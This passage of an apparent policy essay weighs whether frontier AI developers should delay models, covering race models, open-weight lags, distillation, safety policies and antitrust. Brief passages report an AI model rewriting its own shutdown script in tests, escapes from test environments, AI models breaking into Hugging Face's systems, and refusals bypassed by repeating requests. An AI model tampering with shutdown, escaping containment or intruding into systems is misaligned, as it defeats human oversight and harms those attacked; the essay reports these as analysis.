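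The developers in that model choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do both over time. Pushing the technology further raises each company's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends the profits of both. Each company continues regardless of its rival while the risk is low, but once the risk is high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too.

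In the model, each company compares how fast further development raises its profits with the risk of disaster. If another month of work would raise all future profits by 3%, a company that expects its rival not to advance will continue until the monthly risk of disaster reaches 3%. That risk is alarming for anyone who does not share in the profits. If the companies can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than this point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, both may continue until disaster happens. The risk in the model comes from developing the technology rather than selling it, so the model applies better to pauses in training than to late releases. It also treats stopping as permanent, whereas Anthropic plans to start again in January.

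Tan reaches the bleaker conclusion that the prospect of a larger disaster does nothing to slow the race if the disaster would ruin every player equally. Each player would suffer the same harm whether it went first or second, so the harm cancels out when the player compares the two options. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or having the winner share the prize. Liability would make developers consider the harm in their decisions, though no court could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

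The result depends on the second developer getting almost nothing. The market has not worked that way so far, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all led at different times and none has kept the lead for long. That could change if one developer's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others' did. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the facts for decisions in 2026, because the heads of two leading developers have publicly described the problem it models. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it.

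### Google and the first Claude

Before ChatGPT, Google was cautious about offering a chatbot to the public, even though it had developed much of the underlying technology. Siegler says this should have given it a years-long head start. OpenAI launched first, in November 2022, and caught Google unprepared, which is the event that *p*(*d*) stands for.

Google's wait does badly under the break-even rule. Google lost the chance to be first in a huge new market, and there is little sign that it used the time to prepare a better product, since it stumbled when it entered. It later recovered. It fell behind again in 2026 but had the top model in October.

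Google could afford to catch up because it had an enormous advertising business. Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak, so Google's recovery is weak evidence of how a company like Anthropic would fare. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is a better comparison. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this "had real commercial consequences, but set the culture of the company". Anthropic still went on to build a very large business, much of it with companies and programmers.

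So *S* was large for both Google and Anthropic, but neither lost the whole market. Both are survivors, though, and a list of today's frontier companies would leave out any developer that waited in 2022 and then ran out of money. Nobody knows how much more Google or Anthropic would have earned by going first. When they waited, few companies could build a comparable chatbot. By autumn 2026 many could, so a developer that waited as long would see several rivals pass it, although each might lead for only a few weeks.

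## How open-weight models change the calculation

Some of the rivals that could overtake a waiting developer give their models away, and hosting companies then compete to offer these open-weight models cheaply. A developer considering a delay therefore has to estimate when an open-weight model will match the one it is holding back, and whether the delay would change that date.

### Where open-weight models stand

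In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 46.6 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Amazon's new Ergo with 38, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). The leading closed models scored 11 or 12 points higher than Kimi. Other recent open models include DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and the trillion-weight Large 4, which the Paris company Mistral released in late October.

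The gap varies a lot from test to test. These percentages come from the Kimi K3.1 Pro results in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding and agent tasks) | 65.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
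| Terminal-Bench-Science | 38.1 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 74.7 | no score | 54.4 | 91.0 | 100 |

All five models score similarly on science questions, but the closed models score much higher on Terminal-Bench-Science. The closed models may be better than the table suggests, because their scores include some requests that were sent to a weaker fallback model.

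Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months an open model takes to match a closed one. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, and in September Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. In the newest estimate, Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model on a measure called the Progress Index, while Ergo took 177 days to reach that of Claude Fable 5, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

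Other tests show longer lags. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind the leading American models. The choice of test explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a customer would notice.

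Lags like these are usually measured from a closed model's release. If a developer holds back a finished model, the measured lag shrinks even though no open model has improved. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months in 2026, and a lag measured from its release leaves those months out.

### Cheap substitutes

Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A customer who can tell when a task has failed could try Ergo first and pay for Opus only on the 35% of tasks that Ergo fails, which would cost about 45% as much as using Opus for everything. Anthropic would lose nearly two thirds of that customer's business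 even though Opus scored higher.

Open models already handle a lot of work. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open-weight models were eight of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to hundreds of models. Seven of the eight were Chinese. But closed developers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. The two figures are about a year apart and cover only one marketplace, so they don't establish a trend. Still, customers seem to use open models for bulk work and pay closed developers for difficult tasks.

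Some customers cannot use the best open models. In 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reported that several organisations said they avoided Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Hardware is another obstacle. The full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, so most customers have to pay a hosting company to run it. Mozilla found that the best open model that would fit on a single server scored ten points below the top score.

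In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model. A few days later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell almost 20%, Understanding AI reports. Investors seem to have feared that good models would soon need fewer expensive chips, but developers have since bought far more of them, as Meta's spending shows. The fall did not require any American developer to delay a model, so an open rival can hurt a company's shares even if the company releases everything on time.

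Cheap open-weight substitutes affect the decision to wait less than one might expect. If an open model takes half of a developer's monthly profit, the developer loses half as much by waiting, but the improved model will also earn half as much. The break-even rule therefore requires the same percentage improvement as before. The delay does cost less in dollars. In the earlier example of a model earning $1 billion a month, the cost would fall from $1.65 billion to about $0.83 billion, and the delay would need to reduce the chance of a $300 billion accident by only 0.28 percentage points instead of 0.55.

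Open models may also make quality more valuable. If customers pay a closed developer only for what open models cannot do, its profit depends on how far ahead it is. A developer 12 points ahead of the best open model would increase its lead by a third if it gained four points during a delay and the open model did not improve. Because open models do improve, the developer would need to gain more than four points to increase its lead that much.

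### Would the open model arrive later too?

The largest effect comes from timing. Suppose other developers, working independently, will match a new closed model with an open one four months from now. If the closed developer delays release by six weeks, it has two and a half months to sell its model instead of four, so the delay has to raise monthly profit by 60% to break even.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, instead strengthens the case for delay. If followers can learn only from the released model and need four months to do so, the developer gets a four-month lead whenever it releases, so almost any improvement justifies the wait.

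Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the open model would arrive in *T* months without a delay, and each month of delay postpones it by *s* months. After a delay of *d* months, the improved model must earn *T*/(*T* − (1 − *s*)*d*) times the original monthly profit. The table gives the required rise for a six-week delay.

| Months until an open model matches it | Open model's date does not move | Open model's date moves by half the delay |
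|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 60% | 23% |
| 6 | 33% | 14% |
| 8 | 23% | 10% |

Many customers stay with a developer after followers match its model. These figures are calculated as if a matched model were worthless, so the true requirements are probably lower in both columns. But the developer's older models are already public, and followers can keep copying them during the delay, while the developer depends on them for its income.

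One company's delay may also fail to hold followers back because they can distil other companies' models. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's, according to a Reuters report summarised in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. If only Anthropic waits, followers can still distil the best model its competitors have released. The second column of the table is therefore more realistic when several frontier developers wait together.

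### How much does distillation explain?

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The same month, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns. The accused companies have either denied such claims or not commented. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

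Z.ai recently missed its November launch date for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation, according to two sources in the Reuters report behind Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models*. The delay is good evidence that distillation matters, because better blocking would hardly have slowed a company that did not rely on distillation.

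The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American developers block many hacking requests, so a company distilling their models cannot collect many good hacking answers to train on. This is plausible, but Moonshot may also have trained the model less on hacking.

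Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in its architecture. The model's size probably mattered too. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks this accounts for many of the gains. He believes that Moonshot did distil Claude, probably Fable 5, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". The timing supports this, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, which might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one. K3.1 Pro then improved on K3 through extensive reinforcement learning, even though American developers had restricted access to their best models, as Hospodářské noviny's *Čínské překvapení* points out.

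Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly slows followers' updates to existing models after pretraining, while a shortage of computing power slows the pretraining of new ones. A closed developer that delays a release would therefore hold back followers' next updates more than their next generation of models. That makes the second column of the table a reasonable guess for a delay of a few weeks, but nobody has measured *s*.

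The share of followers' progress that depends on distillation may be growing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that the stages after pretraining took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. If followers' progress also comes increasingly from these stages, they will benefit more from having good model outputs to learn from.

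Chip restrictions may lengthen the lag in 2027, whatever happens to distillation. Since 19 November, Chinese companies have needed an American licence to use large numbers of advanced chips in overseas data centres. GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, to about the middle of the year. If the lag were eight months instead of four, a closed developer would lose much less by waiting. But the rule does not restrict Amazon, which plans larger models than Ergo, and Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in determining whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

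### If someone will publish it anyway

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. People similarly argue that an individual developer protects nobody by holding back a closed model with safeguards if an open model will soon offer the same dangerous ability without working safeguards.

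Open-weight models weaken the case for delay when the concern is misuse by customers. They also weaken it to some extent when the concern is theft, since a thief gains less from stealing weights when similar ones are free. They do not weaken it for dangers inside the company, because an open model from Moonshot would not make the escapes from OpenAI's test environments any less harmful.

Delaying a closed model reduces misuse, but by less than the length of the delay suggests. If an open model will arrive in four months regardless, malicious customers who can get past the closed model's safeguards would have four months to use it before then. A six-week delay cuts this to two and a half months. It doesn't reduce misuse after the open model arrives, and that period may be worse.

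The argument also holds only if the open model matches the closed one in the dangerous ability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building what users see in an app or website). A week later, the British and American governments' test centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the best American models achieved the most serious kind of attack 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, the best American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

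That gap may already have narrowed a lot. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the governments' tests in July, while K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in the results published with it in October. The real gain could be smaller, because the testers may have used different settings and the answers may have got into the newer model's training data. The gain is still surprising because, according to Hospodářské noviny, Moonshot had limited the model's hacking ability during training. A developer that delays a model because of a specific danger should check the newest open models for that danger, since general rankings and tests from three months earlier may be misleading.

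Amodei accepts a version of this argument for countries. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or those states will get ahead. A six-week delay is well within every estimate of the lag, although several in a row might not be. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead they would need to feel comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that the need to get further ahead first will become a permanent reason not to regulate the pace. A company can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much of its lead it is willing to give up.

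### Time to repair defences

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. Even if an open model is certain to arrive, people can use this time to find and fix weaknesses. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems.

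Defenders need access to a model to benefit from it, so delaying its release can make matters worse. Suppose an open model will arrive in four months. If a developer withholds its own model from everyone for the first six weeks, defenders have only two and a half months to use it before the open model arrives. If the developer gives it to defenders now and to the public six weeks later, defenders keep the full four months. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's staged release of Astra's hacking abilities follow the second approach. A complete delay gives defenders more time only if open-model developers learn mainly from the public release.

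Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in hacking ability has been getting shorter. UK AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026. It warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

Four months is also short for many organisations. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week. A software company may find and fix a flaw quickly, but its customers are protected only once they install the fix, and attackers can exploit the flaw before then. In October, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that the makers of Firefox had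 published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 apiece, and each attack needed only one click from the victim.

Once an open model is released, attackers can use it cheaply. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

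Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, says the defenses that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Defenders who cannot get early access to closed models benefit most from open ones, though attackers get them on the same day.

### Weights that nobody can take back

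A developer of open-weight models has a stronger reason to wait than a developer of closed models. After publishing the weights, it cannot monitor users, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model, and anyone can train the model to stop refusing. Because the decision to publish is irreversible, uncertainty itself justifies waiting.

OpenAI delayed its open model twice in the summer of 2025, first because of a research advance and then, in July, for safety. A week before the new release date, Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August. The wait probably cost OpenAI little revenue, since it made its money from closed models and could keep selling them.

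Developers can also offer an open model through their own service first and publish the weights later. This earns some money during the wait and lets outsiders test the model. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During a similar gap for Kimi K3, the British and American test centres reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot published the weights anyway. A wait like this can improve safety only if the developer is willing to change its plans because of what testers find.

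DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). In a recent evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the company's online filters and in 40% without them. The two decisions differ because people who download the weights get the model without the filters.

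The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it has three levels:

- At L1, the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after standard checks.
- At L2, it matches or beats the best open model but not the best closed ones. An ethics committee must approve publication, which may happen in stages.
- At L3, it matches or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area, and DeepSeek must document a margin of safety before publishing the weights.

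According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek may postpone a model's publication, substitute another version or restrict some abilities if it cannot show that margin. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal and other teams. All are DeepSeek employees. The policy does not yet hold back any particular model.

These levels are relative, so other companies' decisions affect them. If Moonshot publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish more dangerous ones at L1. The reasoning is that a model weaker than one already available adds little risk, but if every company reasons this way, together they could raise the limit one release at a time. DeepSeek also compares its models with closed ones that customers can use, so if OpenAI and Anthropic delay releases, a DeepSeek model will reach L3 sooner, which could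 make DeepSeek more cautious.

### Companies that let others lead

The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon said in 2026 that they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. Siegler notes that this is easy to say for companies that have invested heavily in both OpenAI and Anthropic and are not at the frontier themselves. Microsoft and Amazon want to direct each customer to the model that suits the job and budget, and cheap open models make that service more useful. Neither has given up on building frontier models, and Amazon says it is still working towards one.

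Amazon could take time to rebuild because it had other ways to make money from AI. At Ergo's launch, Amazon executive Peter DeSantis said the company had gone quiet on new models because "we needed some time to retool", according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo* (2026) reports that Amazon built the infrastructure behind Ergo from scratch in 11 months. Meanwhile, it could sell its customers access to other companies' models, and it earns money from the chips and data centres that run them. Under the break-even rule, Amazon has little to lose if a rival takes the market, because that rival may well be its customer. Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from its own models, so it could not have gone quiet for 11 months in the same way.

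## Who can decide to wait, and what binds them

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's policy on catastrophic risks, decide whether to go ahead with a risky model. Version 3.4 of that policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It requires them to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

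### When company policies call for a halt

Anthropic's firmest promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. For example, if bigger and more efficient training together normally brought a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or a gain of about 81 times.

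METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier can't be compared directly with this threshold, because it covered only well-specified tasks and used a different baseline. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger a delay, because Anthropic's promises also depend on its rivals.

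| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
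| Rivals are close, and at least one has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The promise in the top row holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In autumn 2026 a lead could last as little as five weeks, so Anthropic could easily have concluded that it had no significant lead. The bottom row matters most because waiting has the greatest downside when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic can still choose to wait in that situation, and the policy commits it to "strongly consider pausing" where no specific promise applies.

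On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a stricter rule to pause if its safeguards fell behind. That rule dated from the policy's first version in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released a comparable one.

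Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone for years, but a much weaker one against waiting a few weeks, because Anthropic would still be close enough to the frontier to continue that research.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well. OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change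 does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

OpenAI can loosen its rule if a rival is careless, but Anthropic's promise can end if a rival is merely close, so OpenAI's commitment is firmer on paper. Altman has since said that such frameworks mainly covered the release of finished models and that the industry now needs to focus on development, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

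Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after February. The board must approve each change after consultation with the trust, and Anthropic must publish it by the day it takes effect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that a policy the company can change at any time depends on trust in the company.

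Anthropic's employees provide some enforcement. At least 200 of them receive the company's full risk reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. An outside reviewer also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

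### What shareholders can do

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control over the company, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on its share structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

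Anthropic's outside shareholders have less than half the votes and could not replace most of the board, even if they all wanted the company to start pretraining immediately.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company, and the public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore defend a costly delay as good for the public, while directors of an ordinary company, who also have wide discretion, generally have to defend it as good for shareholders in the end. The law doesn't oblige Anthropic's directors to wait, however, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

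Shareholders who dislike a delay can still sell. A lower share price reduces the value of employees' shares and makes it more expensive to raise money, and Anthropic's spending commitments far exceed its cash. The founders can probably ignore impatient investors for six weeks, but doing so for two years would be much harder.

The same arrangement would let the founders go faster than their shareholders wanted. The trust could then change the board, but nobody knows whether it would.

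At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. He can postpone a model, or spend about $140 billion in a year, even if most other shareholders object. Meta is not a public benefit corporation and has no counterpart to Anthropic's trust, so he can also choose the whole board. Because he has a large stake in Meta, he loses a lot when its shares fall. Anthropic's founders would lose less if their company's value fell after they had given away most of their equity, which may make it easier for them to accept an expensive delay.

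### What a listed company must disclose

American securities law doesn't require a listed company to announce every change of plan. The company's disclosure duties depend largely on whether the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When the effect is uncertain, such as lost sales from a late model, materiality depends on both the likelihood and the size of the loss.

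The strictest rules apply to a prospectus, because investors can sue over material errors or omissions in it. Anthropic's prospectus presented the pretraining delay as a decision the company had already made. The wording matters because American courts have sometimes found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has.

Once listed, a company must use its quarterly and annual reports to discuss known trends that are likely to affect its results. It must also report certain events within four business days, such as a change of chief executive or a material cyberattack, but postponing a training run is not one of them. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has a broader rule that generally requires companies to promptly disclose any material information likely to affect the share price. A company also may not tell favoured investors about a delay before it tells the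 public, or claim that a model is on schedule after deciding to delay it.

Whether a six-week delay is material is a close call. In the earlier example of a model that would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, the company lost about $850 million in sales, or 5% of its third-quarter revenue. Accountants often use 5% as a rough starting point for deciding whether a difference is material. A delay of several months would be much harder to keep quiet.

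These rules protect investors' money. Anthropic can satisfy them without disclosing what standard its safeguards must meet before training starts. A company with no public investors doesn't have these duties.

### Why each developer waits for the others

A delay can benefit every developer if they all wait but hurt any developer that waits alone. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to delay a model. Waiting costs a company $1 billion in late sales. If only one waits, it also loses $2 billion of profit to its rival. Each company that waits reduces the chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry, which saves the two companies an expected $0.8 billion each. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, compared with neither waiting.

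| | B continues | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +2.8, B: −2.2 |
| **A waits** | A: −2.2, B: +2.8 | A: +0.6, B: +0.6 |

If B waits, A gets $2.8 billion by continuing and $0.6 billion by waiting. If B continues, A loses $2.2 billion by waiting and nothing by continuing. A therefore continues whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with nothing, although each would have had $0.6 billion if both had waited.

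The dilemma depends on how much each company's wait saves the other. With these costs, it exists if the saving is between $0.5 billion and $3 billion. If the saving is smaller, even a joint delay loses the companies money, and if it is larger, each would wait without being asked. The table leaves out harm to everyone else, so a joint delay could be good for the public even when it loses both companies money.

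A promise to wait if the other company waits doesn't solve this, because each company would still gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than $2.2 billion for continuing would solve it.

The problem is easier if waiting prevents accidents only when both companies do it. Suppose a joint delay saves each company $4 billion, while waiting alone saves nothing. Each company then gains $3 billion if both wait, but only $2 billion if it goes ahead while the other waits. Each wants to wait as long as it is confident that the other will. Reliable information could therefore be enough to get both to wait, which is one argument for embedded evaluators. Amodei calls them the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

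### Promises to slow down together

Employees asked for coordination before their chief executives did. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help deliberately slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The signatories can't order a delay, but AI companies need their work to train models, so their support makes a slowdown easier to carry out.

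In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development alongside other labs, but that some labs might not agree, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). This is roughly company A's position in the table. A few days later he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies should do what they could on their own before relying on governments.

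Anthropic moved in the same direction. Its first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, but its November measures had no such condition.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

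Each signatory agreed to set up controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The board committee is probably the part most relevant to delay, since it gives directors information they could use to challenge a chief executive who wanted to press on. But the accord doesn't commit anyone to delay a model.

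Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which could turn a company's promise to pause into a legal duty. But thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with that law, so the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary unless they also appear there. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July break-in. Such reports may persuade a regulator to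 act, but the duty to file them does not require a developer to wait.

### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

Developers that agree with each other to slow down may break antitrust law. The main American statute, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to restrict what they sell. Two companies deciding whether to raise their prices can face payoffs like those in the table, except that their gain comes from customers rather than from avoiding accidents. A company that breaks the law risks criminal fines, and its customers can sue for three times their losses.

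A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to delay AI models. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government antitrust case that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. An agreement to delay AI for safety has a better purpose than the carmakers' alleged conspiracy, but it would also keep a better product from customers.

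A developer can legally delay its own model for its own reasons, even after seeing a rival do so, as long as the two have not agreed to it. Competitors can usually write safety standards together, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law. An agreement not to start large training runs before March would be much riskier. A direct offer to slow down if a named rival does would also be much riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that invited competitors to collude. Trump's signature on the accord does not by itself exempt the signatories from antitrust law.

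Altman's and Amodei's positions on the legal barriers to coordination are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to *begin*, and his examples, such as independent auditors and safety cases, are things OpenAI can do alone. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, which is probably true of shared limits on the pace of development.

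### A waiting period in law

A law that makes every developer wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. It would also keep a developer that waited from losing $2 billion to a rival, provided the rival obeyed the same law.

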